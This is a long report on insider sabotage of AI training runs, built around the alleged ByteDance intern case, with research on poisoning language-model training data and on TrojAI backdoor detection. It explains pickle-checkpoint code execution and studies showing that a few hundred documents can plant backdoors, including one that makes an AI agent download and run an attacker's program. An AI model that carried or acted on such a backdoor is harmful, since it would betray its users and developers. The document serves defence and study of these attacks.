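Training programs shuffle their data in a repeatable way. PyTorch normally adds the number of the current pass through the data to a fixed seed. Every GPU computes the same shuffled order from the sum and reads a different share of that order. In the altered version that the colleagues say they found on 30 July 2024, the current time in nanoseconds replaced the seed. GPUs that read the clock at slightly different moments would each get a different order, so their shares would overlap.

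According to Z Finance, some examples would then repeat dozens of times and many would drop out. The second half of this is right, but the first is an exaggeration. Suppose that N GPUs shuffle independently and each reads 1/N of the data. The chance that none of them picks a particular example is

(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 0.37

So in one pass, the run would miss about 37% of the examples, read another 37% once, and read the remaining 26% or so more than once, though almost never more than a handful of times. The next pass would miss a different 37%. If only one machine in 100 had the altered code, the run would miss about 1% of the data in each pass.

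Training usually tolerates clock-based shuffling well, so it is a poor explanation for hangs or collapsing runs, but it makes debugging harder. After a sudden jump in the loss, engineers often go back to an earlier checkpoint and run the same data again to see whether a bad batch caused it. If the clock sets the seed, they get different data each time and the fault may not return. The change that the colleagues describe finding on a working machine is among the least harmful on their list, and their case for the more destructive ones rests mainly on the scripts in Tian's directory.

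An ordinary oversight can have the same effect, because researchers often forget to set one of the several seeds a program uses. Logging the IDs of the examples in each batch makes the problem easy to see. Two runs of the same job with the same seed should produce identical lists, though the loss may differ slightly for harmless reasons.

To find the cause, an investigator then has to check the installed software. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award* says the changes were made inside containers, where Git did not track them. Git normally records changes to a project's own code but not to the packages it uses. The file a container starts from also has a hash, but that hash covers only the software as supplied and doesn't change if someone edits the container after it starts. The investigator therefore has to hash the files on the running machine and compare the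 results with hashes of the official release.

### Stalled jobs and killed processes

Two of the alleged methods stop a run. In one, a machine very occasionally skips a collective operation, which leaves the whole job hanging. In the other, someone ends one of the job's processes, with much the same result. Both look like a network fault or a failed GPU. Z Finance reports that the Goku team discussed whether the network switches were losing small amounts of data.

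Recording where each GPU is in the program when the job hangs helps engineers tell a skipped operation from a hardware fault. A GPU that has failed or slowed down is behind the others, while one that has skipped an operation is ahead, because it has moved on while they are still waiting. An ordinary programming error can also send one GPU ahead, so engineers would then have to compare its software with that of a healthy machine.

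Z Finance puts the alleged chance of a skip at between about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 2 million. If that chance applied to each of 800 GPUs once per 10-second step, the job would hang about once every 1 to 7 hours, which fits the colleagues' statement that Goku could hardly run for two or three hours. If only one machine with eight GPUs had the altered code, the job would hang about once every 4 to 30 days. The colleagues' description is plausible if the code was on many machines, or if each step included many collective operations, as it often does in large models.

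Of the alleged acts, killing processes is the closest to what Tian admits. Linux may kill a process when memory runs out, but it leaves a message in the system log. If someone cancels a job through the Slurm scheduler, Slurm records the account that did it. If someone kills a process directly on the machine, there may be neither record, only a note that an outside signal ended the process. Linux can record which account sent the signal, but only if administrators turned this on beforehand.

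An ordinary user cannot normally kill another user's process, so it matters what access Tian had. His colleagues claim that scripts used administrator rights to replace parts of PyTorch, 快科技 reports. According to 字母榜, Tian was asked whether he had done the same thing as A, the intern whose jobs he stopped. He said he had not, because A had administrator rights and was more open about it, which seemed to suggest that his own access was different. If Tian had no such rights, he presumably got into A's jobs through a shared account or some other route. ByteDance's records of who could use administrator commands in summer 2024 would help check both his version of events and his colleagues'.

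### Why counting failures detects little

If altered code gives a job a 1-in-10,000 chance of stalling at each 10-second step, the job stalls about every 28 hours on average, or six times a week. Llama 3's training had about 54 unexpected interruptions a week, so six more would raise the count to 60. If failures are independent, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 7.4, the square root of its average, and chance alone would produce at least 60 interruptions in roughly one week out of four. The excess would take about six weeks to reach two standard deviations, even if the normal failure rate never changed.

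Goku was much smaller. At the failure rates other operators report, a job on 100 servers should fail between one and five times a week, so six extra stalls would at least double the total. An increase that large would be visible in a count of failures, and the colleagues did know for months that Goku was failing too often. But they could not determine the cause from the number of failures alone.

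### Comparing machines, people and files

Sorting the failures by the server where they began is more informative than counting the weekly total. Llama 3 ran on 2,048 servers, so 54 failures a week spread at random would average about 0.03 per server. The chance that any server in the cluster would start three in the same week is below 1%. Three stalls that begin on one server are therefore much more noticeable than six extra stalls in the weekly total. The usual cause is a bad component, so this pattern identifies a server to examine but does not yet identify a culprit.

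The Goku team apparently narrowed the failures to individual machines. 虎嗅网 describes the same program running normally on 99 machines and failing on one, then recovering after a restart. Z Finance adds that when engineers took such a machine out of the job, it passed tests of its computing and communication. A pass makes a software cause more likely, but it doesn't rule out a hardware fault, because some of those come and go. Standard tests often run their own programs, so they may never use the file that someone has altered.

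The 99 healthy machines also gave the team 99 reference copies of the installed software. Comparing hashes across the cluster could have identified a changed file in minutes, even if nobody knew what to look for. If someone had altered every machine in the same way, the copies would all match, and the team would have to compare them with the official release to find the change. As far as the press accounts show, the team found the change by inspecting one machine by hand, after at least two months of failures.

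Login records can then connect machines to people. Tian's login to the altered machine is some evidence against him, but his explanation that he wanted to study the code could be true, since members of his group constantly debugged shared systems. A pattern across several machines would be stronger evidence. If someone logs in to 10 of 100 machines at random, the chance that these include five particular machines is about 1 in 300,000. But people don't choose machines at random, and engineers log in to machines that are failing, so an investigator should count only logins before the first fault and check whether the same person also used many machines that never failed.

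Grouping runs by the files they share can expose a corrupted input. If every failed LlamaGen run read one copy of T5 and the runs that read another copy succeeded, the first copy is the most likely cause, even if the failures look different. Some of these failures would occur on healthy machines and under accounts nobody had misused, so comparing runs by machine or by account could miss them.

Replaying part of a run helps engineers decide which comparison to make next, because the result depends on where the original fault was. They start from an earlier checkpoint on clean machines, with the official software and the same data, seed and shared files.

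| Alleged change | Likely result of the replay |
|---|---|
| Noise in T5 or its saved features | The same bad result, until someone replaces the shared file |
| Reversed or oversized updates | Different weights from the first affected step onward |
| Shuffling by the clock | A repeatable order, different from that of the original run |
| Skipped operation or killed process | The run continues past the point where it stopped |
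| Hidden code in a checkpoint | The code may run again, because the replay loads the same file |

If a replay produces different weights, the cause could be sabotage or a GPU that returned a wrong answer. Replay can show whether the problem was in the inputs or in how they were processed. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the Goku team could replay training systematically, and an exact replay was impossible if the data order changed every time.

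The scripts found on 31 July need the same care. According to 凤凰网科技, some of them dealt with data sampling and gradients, and the colleagues matched them to earlier failures. Such matches are easy to find afterwards when the failures are as common as hangs and sudden jumps in the loss. The evidence would be stronger if the altered file from 30 July were identical to one in Tian's directory, because that would connect the scripts to a working machine. If Goku's failures also fell from about eight a day to the normal one to five a week when Tian lost his access, and nothing else changed, bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation. ByteDance should have the records for both checks.

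### How a checkpoint can run code

The remaining allegation concerns hidden code that could restart the interference. 虎嗅网 says Tian left a backdoor on the shared disk through which he could send commands to other machines. 字母榜 says he used a checkpoint to create a login backdoor that triggered later attacks automatically. The two accounts may describe one method or two. In either case, engineers would see a fault return after they had cleaned a machine, and they might blame hardware that had not been properly repaired.

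Loading a checkpoint can run code because of the way Python traditionally saves data. A model in memory includes lists, labels and other objects as well as numbers, and Python's pickle format saves them as a series of instructions for rebuilding them. Some of these instructions tell Python to call a named function with certain inputs. Unless the loading program restricts which functions a file may name, someone can add an instruction unrelated to the model, and Python will carry it out while opening the file.

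Code planted in a checkpoint runs with the permissions of whoever loads it, as with an altered Python environment. The system log will therefore show that person's account starting an unexpected program. To find out who planted the code, investigators need the storage system's record of who last wrote to the checkpoint.

The code can also alter the model itself. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes an experiment on GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI language model. The researchers added code to the model file that changed a small part of the model as it loaded, and the model then gave dangerous medical advice. The added code made the file less than 0.1% larger. The weights stored in the file were unchanged, so comparing them with the originals would not have revealed the tampering. A hash of the complete file would still have changed,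 because the file included the added code.

The alleged tampering would not have required a flaw in a particular library. am730's *TikTok母企字節跳動實習生向AI訓練模型「投毒」被炒 否認損失慘重* (2024), a Hong Kong newspaper report, repeats a rumour that the intern had exploited a Hugging Face vulnerability to plant code in the company's shared models. ByteDance has not confirmed this. Pickle files can run code as a documented feature, and in spring 2024 PyTorch's standard loading function still allowed this by default. Someone with write access to shared checkpoints could therefore have planted code without exploiting a vulnerability, and someone with administrator rights could have tampered with training without using a checkpoint at all.

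### What safer formats change

Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, leaves out the instructions. A file contains a short description of each block of numbers (its name, type, shape and position), followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program reads them into memory without needing to call any function named in the file. Trail of Bits recommends this format.

PyTorch has a weights-only setting for loading files that still use pickle. It allows only the instructions needed to rebuild weights and a short list of other approved types. PyTorch made this the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Older programs may still use unrestricted loading, and engineers can switch back to it when a checkpoint contains something not on the list.

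Trail of Bits had argued in 2024 that restricted loaders of this kind were ineffective because a determined attacker could get around them. A flaw that PyTorch's maintainers disclosed in April 2025 partly supported this. In versions up to 2.5.1, a specially made file could run code even with the weights-only setting on. Version 2.6 had already fixed the flaw. The setting still blocks the simple form of the attack, but it depends on the checking code having no mistakes, whereas safetensors leaves much less to check.

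Neither measure would have protected LlamaGen from the noise its team describes. A safetensors file can contain corrupted weights, and the program that loads it cannot detect the corruption. To detect it, the team needs a hash from a trusted source, stored where people who can edit the weights cannot edit the hash.

Teams often keep the optimiser state and seeds needed to resume a run in a separate pickle file next to the safetensors one. If a program loads the pickle file without restrictions, code hidden in it can still run. An insider who can edit the launch script or Python packages does not need to hide code in a checkpoint, because these have to run for training to start.

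## The 250-document experiment: how small a covert change to training data can be

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting a model's training data. The researchers were able to plant a backdoor in language models of four sizes with 250 documents each. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the largest model's training text.

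The noise that Tian allegedly added to LlamaGen's shared features visibly ruined its images, but a backdoor can leave a model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, so its developers may never have a reason to look for one.

### Four model sizes and 72 models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

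The backdoor was harmless by design. If a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, the model would produce gibberish instead of a normal continuation. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that the model considers unlikely:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_n) / n)

Here p₁ to p_n are the probabilities of the n tokens in the text. If each token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were picking from 20 equally likely tokens each time.

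For the test, each model continued 300 ordinary passages, once with the trigger phrase at the end and once without it as a control. The researchers counted the backdoor as successful if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably degraded. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 with 250 poisoned documents, and the backdoor failed with 100. Graphs that Anthropic published with the study show that the controls stayed normal, with a perplexity below about 50 for the smallest model and about 30 for the others.

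The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the training text and the approximate rise in perplexity late in training, read from Anthropic's graphs.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
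| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the backdoor did not get weaker. Its strength depended on how many poisoned documents a model had trained on. In the two largest models, the backdoor began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, however much clean text the model had trained on by then. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example. Clean text also contains almost nothing that would contradict the backdoor, because the trigger phrase doesn't occur in it.

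Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general model into an assistant. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced the switch more than 80% of the time, whether the set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. Fine-tuning data is smaller than pretraining data, and a company's own staff and contractors often write it, so an insider may be able to reach it more easily than pretraining data.

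### Why the number matters for an insider

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents as long as the 250 used in the experiment. The reduction to 250 helps outsiders less than it seems to. Anthropic argues that an outsider's main difficulty was always getting a particular page into a company's dataset, and that anyone who could do that could also make the page longer.

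An insider who can write to the dataset doesn't have that difficulty and could add 155,000 documents almost as easily as 250. For an insider, the main advantage of needing so few is that the change is hard to notice. At about four bytes per token, the 420,000 tokens in those 250 documents take up roughly 2 megabytes. The Apertus team's training text filled about 63 terabytes, some 30 million times as much, so nobody would notice the difference in total size.

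Reading samples of the data would not help much either. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training text contained about 260 million of them, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Software can search the whole dataset and could probably recognise gibberish. But later work on a more harmful backdoor found that poisoned text can look like ordinary documentation, which is much harder for a filter to detect.

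The insider would also leave fewer traces than in the ByteDance case. They might need only write access to one file before the run reads it, and would not have to alter PyTorch, log in to a colleague's machine or stop a job. The main evidence would be the storage system's record of who wrote to that file.

### The run finishes and the tests pass

Souly and colleagues gave the German-switching model eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and every score was within one percentage point of the clean model's. Repeating one test on the clean model had produced a score 1.5 points from its published value, so the differences were within ordinary variation.

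Poisoning that damages a model's general quality works differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality followed an approximate power law:

loss of quality ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

Halder and colleagues fitted the constants C and a to their results, and both changed with the model's size and the stage of training. They also proved that in a simple, smooth model of training, a would normally be 2. With that exponent, reducing the share to a thousandth reduces the damage to a millionth. Someone who wants to ruin a model therefore needs a substantial share of its data, and Halder and colleagues used larger shares than backdoor studies do. A backdoor needs only enough examples to teach one response, and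 these make up such a tiny share of the data that the general damage would be too small to measure.

The methods that would have helped the Goku team are not much use here, because the loss falls normally, no machine behaves differently from the others, and replaying the run from the same files would produce the same backdoor.

### Does the backdoor survive later training?

The 2025 result has limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm, and Anthropic says it is unknown whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, less than a hundredth of the two trillion in one Meta model. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training companies give models before release.

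A follow-up in October 2026, with two of the same authors, tested a harmful behaviour and included a full course of later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into AI agents that run commands on a computer. When an agent encountered the trigger, the backdoor made it download and run an attacker's program.

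With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model did this on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smaller models on 51.9% and 13.1%. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked, so the largest model's result corresponds to an average success rate of at least 8% per attempt. Ordinary tests again did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

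The backdoor worked far less often when Hu and colleagues used a small number of documents. The 92.7% came from a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, whereas the low-dose tests used a rare string of characters. At the full dose, that string worked on 20.0% of prompts in the comparison run. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, it worked on 1.4%. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. The 1.4% is uncertain because it comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%. It seems that a few hundred thousand tokens can plant a harmful backdoor that survives later training, but at this model size it rarely works. A developer with millions of users might still regard 1.4% as serious.

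Other experiments give conflicting results on how much later training helps. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated a backdoor that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training, with data from the same public collection, but their backdoor barely changed (92.0% before, 91.3% after). This may be because the first backdoor made models answer harmful requests, which this training discourages, while the second made an agent run a command, which the training data hardly covers.

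The German-switching backdoor fits this explanation. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated it from one model by training the model to answer German questions in English. They could do this because they knew what behaviour to correct. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can only hope that the usual safety training happens to cover it.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, about 40% at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 1.3 billion. That experiment measured a general preference for one name over another, so the two results don't directly conflict. Neither experiment used a model above 4 billion parameters, so extending either trend to the largest models would be a guess.

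### Looking for backdoors in finished models

If the data might be poisoned, a developer could instead test the finished model for backdoors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a multi-year programme on this problem, called TrojAI, in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods. One looks for unusual statistics in the weights. It is fast, and works best on small models when the detector has similar models for comparison. The other searches for an input that triggers suspicious behaviour. It needs far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

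The evaluators scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1.0. Every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time and used a fixed phrase to produce a fixed response.

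The evaluators then tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models are a small sample, and weak backdoors were not always harder to find. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the median detector's score fell by less than 0.05. Still, the language-model result is worrying because a backdoor that rarely works can be useful to an attacker with many attempts. Hu and colleagues' 2,500-document backdoor, at 1.4%, is far weaker than any in the round with perfect scores.

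In another TrojAI experiment, with a median score of 0.993, researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to recognise when a backdoor was active. They needed examples containing the trigger to train it, so they had to know the trigger already. A developer could use such a classifier to watch for a known backdoor while people use the model, but not to find out whether an unknown one exists.

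Detectors can also raise false alarms. Clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors can mistake these for backdoors. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones, fewer than 2% of the models it flags would have a backdoor. A developer would need other evidence before discarding a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

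### Can checking the model replace protecting the data?

On this evidence, a developer cannot rely on detectors to find a backdoor. They did best on small models with reliable backdoors, and TrojAI left models above 7 billion parameters largely unexplored. Finding a backdoor also doesn't solve the problem, because Reese and colleagues found no way to be certain that one had been completely removed. The safe response would be to correct the data and train again, which requires a trustworthy copy of the data.

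Reese and colleagues also consider insiders a serious threat because insiders already have access that outsiders must break in to get. Most of their examples involve stolen code or trade secrets, but they cite ByteDance as the exception and conclude that even a junior insider could substantially threaten AI models. Their source is an early press report, and nothing public shows that anyone planted a backdoor in a ByteDance model's learned behaviour. When they tried TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks, but the detectors have limits, so this is only mildly reassuring.

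One proposed defence is Apple's practice of frequently replacing computing environments with fresh copies to erase unauthorised changes. This would remove an altered PyTorch package from a training machine, but not a poisoned dataset on shared storage.

Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers have to choose their documents before defenders inspect the data and the model. This is less true of insiders, who may know what the inspection covers and may be able to edit the files afterwards. Restricting write access once the data has passed inspection would restore much of the defenders' advantage. Comparing the files with the approved copy would then reveal any later change, even if nobody could work out its purpose.

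Protecting the files doesn't remove poison that was already in the text when the team collected it, so model checks are still worth running. Hu and colleagues also recommend screening an agent's commands before they run, which can block a harmful action even if nobody has found the backdoor that caused it.

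## Kyoto University, Cisco and Eaton: damage by authorised users of other shared systems

ByteDance has never published its evidence against Tian, and the poisoning experiments took place under laboratory conditions. Three cases from outside AI training are better documented. At Kyoto University in 2021, a supplier's faulty update to a backup program accidentally deleted 34 million research files. In 2018, a former Cisco engineer deleted 456 of the company's virtual machines and later pleaded guilty. At an Ohio company that the local press identified as Eaton, a developer planted code that locked thousands of people out of the network in 2019, and a jury convicted him in 2025.

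### Kyoto University: an update that deleted 34 million files

Users of Kyoto University's supercomputer kept their research on /LARGE0, a disk system that many groups shared. Between 17:32 on 14 December 2021 and 12:43 on 16 December, the backup program deleted about 77 terabytes of files belonging to 14 groups. These figures come from *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021), a notice to users in which the university at first put the possible loss at nearly 100 terabytes.

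Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the machine, had just updated the program. The program routinely deleted log files more than 10 days old. To make the code easier to read, HPE's engineers renamed the variable that specified where to delete files. They then copied the new version over the old one while the old one was still running. HPE admitted this in a letter of apology, which appears in translation in The Stack's *HPE software update wipes 77TB from Japanese supercomputer*.

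Bash, which runs such scripts, reads them piece by piece instead of loading the whole file first. HPE's description implies that Bash ran the beginning of the old version, which stored the location under the old name, and then the end of the new version, which tried to read it under the new name. The new name had no value yet, and by default Bash replaces such a name with nothing. If the word "logs" drops out of a command meant to clean the folder "logs" on a disk, the command cleans the whole disk.

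The dates support this explanation. The tool that selected the files counts age in whole days, so "more than 10 days" means at least 11. The university lost only files that nobody had updated since 17:32 on 3 December, exactly 11 days before the deletions began.

The error came from replacing the script in the middle of a run. An ordinary test would probably have missed it, because the new script should have worked correctly when run from start to finish. Mc Gowran (2022), in *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University*, reports that HPE promised to verify updates before applying them and to retrain its engineers. Verification would help only if engineers also rehearsed the installation.

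Limiting the script's permissions would have protected the research files even if nobody had foreseen the error. Deleting old logs requires write access only to the log folder, so the script could have run under an account that was unable to delete research files. HPE could also have made the script stop with a warning before deleting millions of files, since there were unlikely to be that many old logs.

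### What the university could restore

The university had a mirrored copy of the disk, which the backup program periodically updated to match the original, removing any files no longer there. Where this happened after the deletions, the copies of the deleted files disappeared too, according to a university statement that Gizchina's *Japan's Kyoto University Lost 77TB Important Data* (2021) reproduces in machine translation. Backups could restore the files of ten groups, but not those of the other four.

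RCR Wireless News' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research* reports that about 25 million files, or 28 terabytes, had no backup, and that about 8 terabytes of actual research data were permanently lost. On those figures, backups could not restore nearly three-quarters of the deleted files, but these made up little more than a third of the data by size. RCR attributes the numbers to the university, whose English notice describes the losses that backups could not restore only by the number of groups affected.

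The program deleted an average of about 220 files a second for about 43 hours. People are less likely to miss files that they haven't edited for 11 days, which may be why nobody stopped it sooner. Staff emailed the affected groups on the evening they found out.

### Backups that the same account cannot delete

Kyoto University suspended backups for more than six weeks. It began restarting them on 31 January 2022, after replacing the faulty part of the program with a method that deletes nothing, according to its *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems*. The backup now kept its copy of a file for about a week after the file disappeared from the main disk. The university also advised users to keep copies of important files on another system.

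Keeping deleted files in the backup for a week would have been enough in December 2021, because staff noticed the loss within two days. This delay offers less protection against sabotage, because someone whose account can delete both the originals and the backups can destroy everything in one session, however long the backup system normally keeps deleted files.

Dividing these permissions is safer. The backup system can read the cluster's files through an account that cannot change them, and store the copies where no account on the cluster can write. Some storage services can also lock a copy until a set date, and under the strictest settings even an administrator cannot delete it sooner. An insider with full control of the cluster could then spoil the next backup but not the earlier ones. The checkpoint copies that the K2-Horizon team sent to Amazon's cloud would have this protection only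 if the account that uploaded them could not delete them.

A training team needs to keep its backups for longer than a week. Former colleagues say the lead of LlamaGen spent weeks looking for the fault that they blame on Tian. By then, a backup system that kept old versions for a week would have held only the damaged file.

Keeping checkpoints for two months is feasible for a medium-sized model. A checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW is about 840 gigabytes, assuming four bytes for each weight and eight for the optimiser's two running averages. One locked checkpoint a day for 60 days would need about 50 terabytes, less than the 63 terabytes of text the Apertus team stored.

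### Cisco: access that outlived the job

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh worked at Cisco from August 2016 until he resigned in April 2018. According to ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*, he was on a platform team whose work included automation, and his job gave him access to the servers behind Webex Teams, Cisco's video meeting and messaging service. Cisco ran the service on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, on Amazon's hardware.

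On 24 September 2018, five months after leaving, Ramesh entered Cisco's part of Amazon's cloud without permission. He used his own Google cloud account to run code that deleted 456 of the virtual machines. ITPro reports that he used his Amazon access key, a credential that programs use instead of a password.

More than 16,000 Webex Teams accounts stopped working for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million on staff time to repair the damage and refunded over $1 million to customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network*. The department said the incident had not compromised customer data. At an assumed $100 an hour, the repair would have taken about 14,000 hours, or seven people working for a year.

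Those costs suggest that staff time alone could account for ByteDance's $1.1 million claim against Tian. Cisco spent more than that on labour after a deletion whose effects were obvious at once, while the Goku team says it spent months looking for a hidden cause.

Ramesh pleaded guilty in August 2020 to accessing a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage. He admitted ignoring a substantial risk of harm, but not that he meant to cause it. The offence carried up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Pleads Guilty To Damaging Cisco’s Network* (2020). That December a judge sentenced him to two years in prison, a year of supervised release and a $15,000 fine. His motive does not appear in the court documents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Cisco Engineer Gets Two Years for $2.4M WebEx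 Attack*.

### Removing access when someone leaves

Ramesh was legally an intruder by September 2018, but he still had an insider's knowledge and, by ITPro's account, a cloud key from his time as an employee. When an employee leaves, a company usually closes their main account, which controls email and office logins. A cloud key can be separate from that account, in which case it keeps working until it expires or somebody cancels it.

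Companies overlook keys partly because engineers copy them into scripts and automated services. An administrator who finds an old key may not know what depends on it, and may be tempted to leave it active because cancelling it could stop a service that customers are using.

The company can avoid this problem by running its services under team accounts, so that nothing important depends on one person's key. It can also issue keys that expire after a few hours and renew them only for current staff. With a 12-hour limit, a forgotten key would have stopped working within 12 hours of Ramesh's departure. If several people know a password, someone has to change it whenever one of them leaves.

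On a training cluster, a former employee's login key may remain in a shared project account, and a job they started may keep running after they leave. Administrators need a list of everything the person could access, including project groups and outside storage, because the staff directory may show only some of that access.

Tian says he lost all his access at once after ByteDance found him out, which is what a company should aim for. But closing an account doesn't undo its owner's earlier changes. If his former colleagues are right that he hid a backdoor in a checkpoint, the backdoor could still have worked after he lost his access.

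### Eaton: code that depended on its author's account

Davis Lu, a software developer in Houston, began sabotaging his employer's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and his access to them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*. He had worked at the company since November 2007. US prosecutors did not name it, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) cites a Cleveland.com report that it was Eaton, a large power-management company.

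On 4 August 2019 some of the company's servers crashed, and employees could not log in. Lu had added code that kept starting new tasks without properly ending them, until the servers hung or crashed. He also deleted colleagues' profile files. The company investigated and found unauthorised code on a server, according to *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, the Justice Department's 2021 announcement of the indictment.

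Another piece of code, which prosecutors called a kill switch, had no visible effect while Lu's account was enabled in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing staff accounts. When the company disabled the account on 9 September, the code locked out thousands of users around the world.

The Justice Department's two announcements of the sentence differ on what happened to Lu that day. *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* reports that the company dismissed him, while the other reports that it placed him on leave and asked for his laptop. Both give October 2019 as the end of his employment, which fits the second version better.

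Several pieces of evidence connected Lu to the code. He had named the kill switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", and another program "Hakai", Japanese for "destruction". On the day he had to return his laptop, he deleted encrypted data and ran a command that stopped forensic software from recovering it. His search history showed that he had looked up how to gain higher privileges, hide running programs and delete files quickly.

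The name alone would be weak evidence, because a colleague who wanted to frame Lu could have chosen it and tied the code to his account. Framing is a harder explanation for the searches and the deleted data. An engineer might look up any one of those subjects for ordinary reasons, but together the searches match what happened to the company's servers, and the data was deleted on the day he had to give up the laptop.

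A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. On 21 August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, and left the amount of compensation to be decided later. The Justice Department put the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars. APA Justice's *Legal Docket by CourtListener*, an advocacy group's page on the case, describes them as relatively modest, at more than $5,000. Both figures can be correct, because US computer-crime law sets a minimum loss of $5,000 and prosecutors need to allege only that the damage exceeded it.

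### Finding dormant code before a dismissal

Like the backdoors Souly and colleagues planted in language models, the kill switch had no obvious effect until its trigger occurred. The system would have passed any test the company ran while Lu's account was active. But program code is much easier to read than a model's weights, so a search could realistically have found the switch before it triggered.

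The company had a warning when its servers crashed 36 days before the lockout. The Justice Department's announcements do not give the dates when the company found the unauthorised code or began to suspect Lu. If it suspected him before 9 September, it had reason, before disabling his account, to check everything he could have changed.

The simplest check is to compare the installed software with the approved versions, as the Goku team could have done. This works only if the company reviewed the approved versions properly, because otherwise they might contain the same hidden code. Engineers can also search for programs that look up one particular person's account, which ordinary software rarely needs to do.

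Another option is to disable the employee's account in an isolated copy of the system and see what breaks. This can also reveal honest mistakes, such as an important service that still runs under the employee's name. The copy has to include the servers the employee could change, so a large company may find this practical only for a few employees with unusually broad access.

These checks can all miss a hidden program, so administrators also need a way to regain access if one locks them out. Lu's code locked out users when the directory no longer listed his account as active. An emergency account that doesn't depend on the directory can let staff repair such damage, provided that the person leaving has never had access to it.

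The hardest part is deciding whether to search before or after disabling the employee's account. An employee who still has access may notice the search, but disabling the account first may set off the code. The company could start by removing the employee's ability to change important systems while leaving their ordinary login active, and copy their files and the relevant logs before they can delete anything. That would probably not have set off Lu's switch, which depended on whether his account was active.

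But an employee who loses even some access learns that something has changed. Lu began his sabotage after a reorganisation reduced his access, and he still had enough to crash servers. A company that reduces someone's role should therefore check whether their remaining permissions fit the new job.

### What carries over to a training cluster

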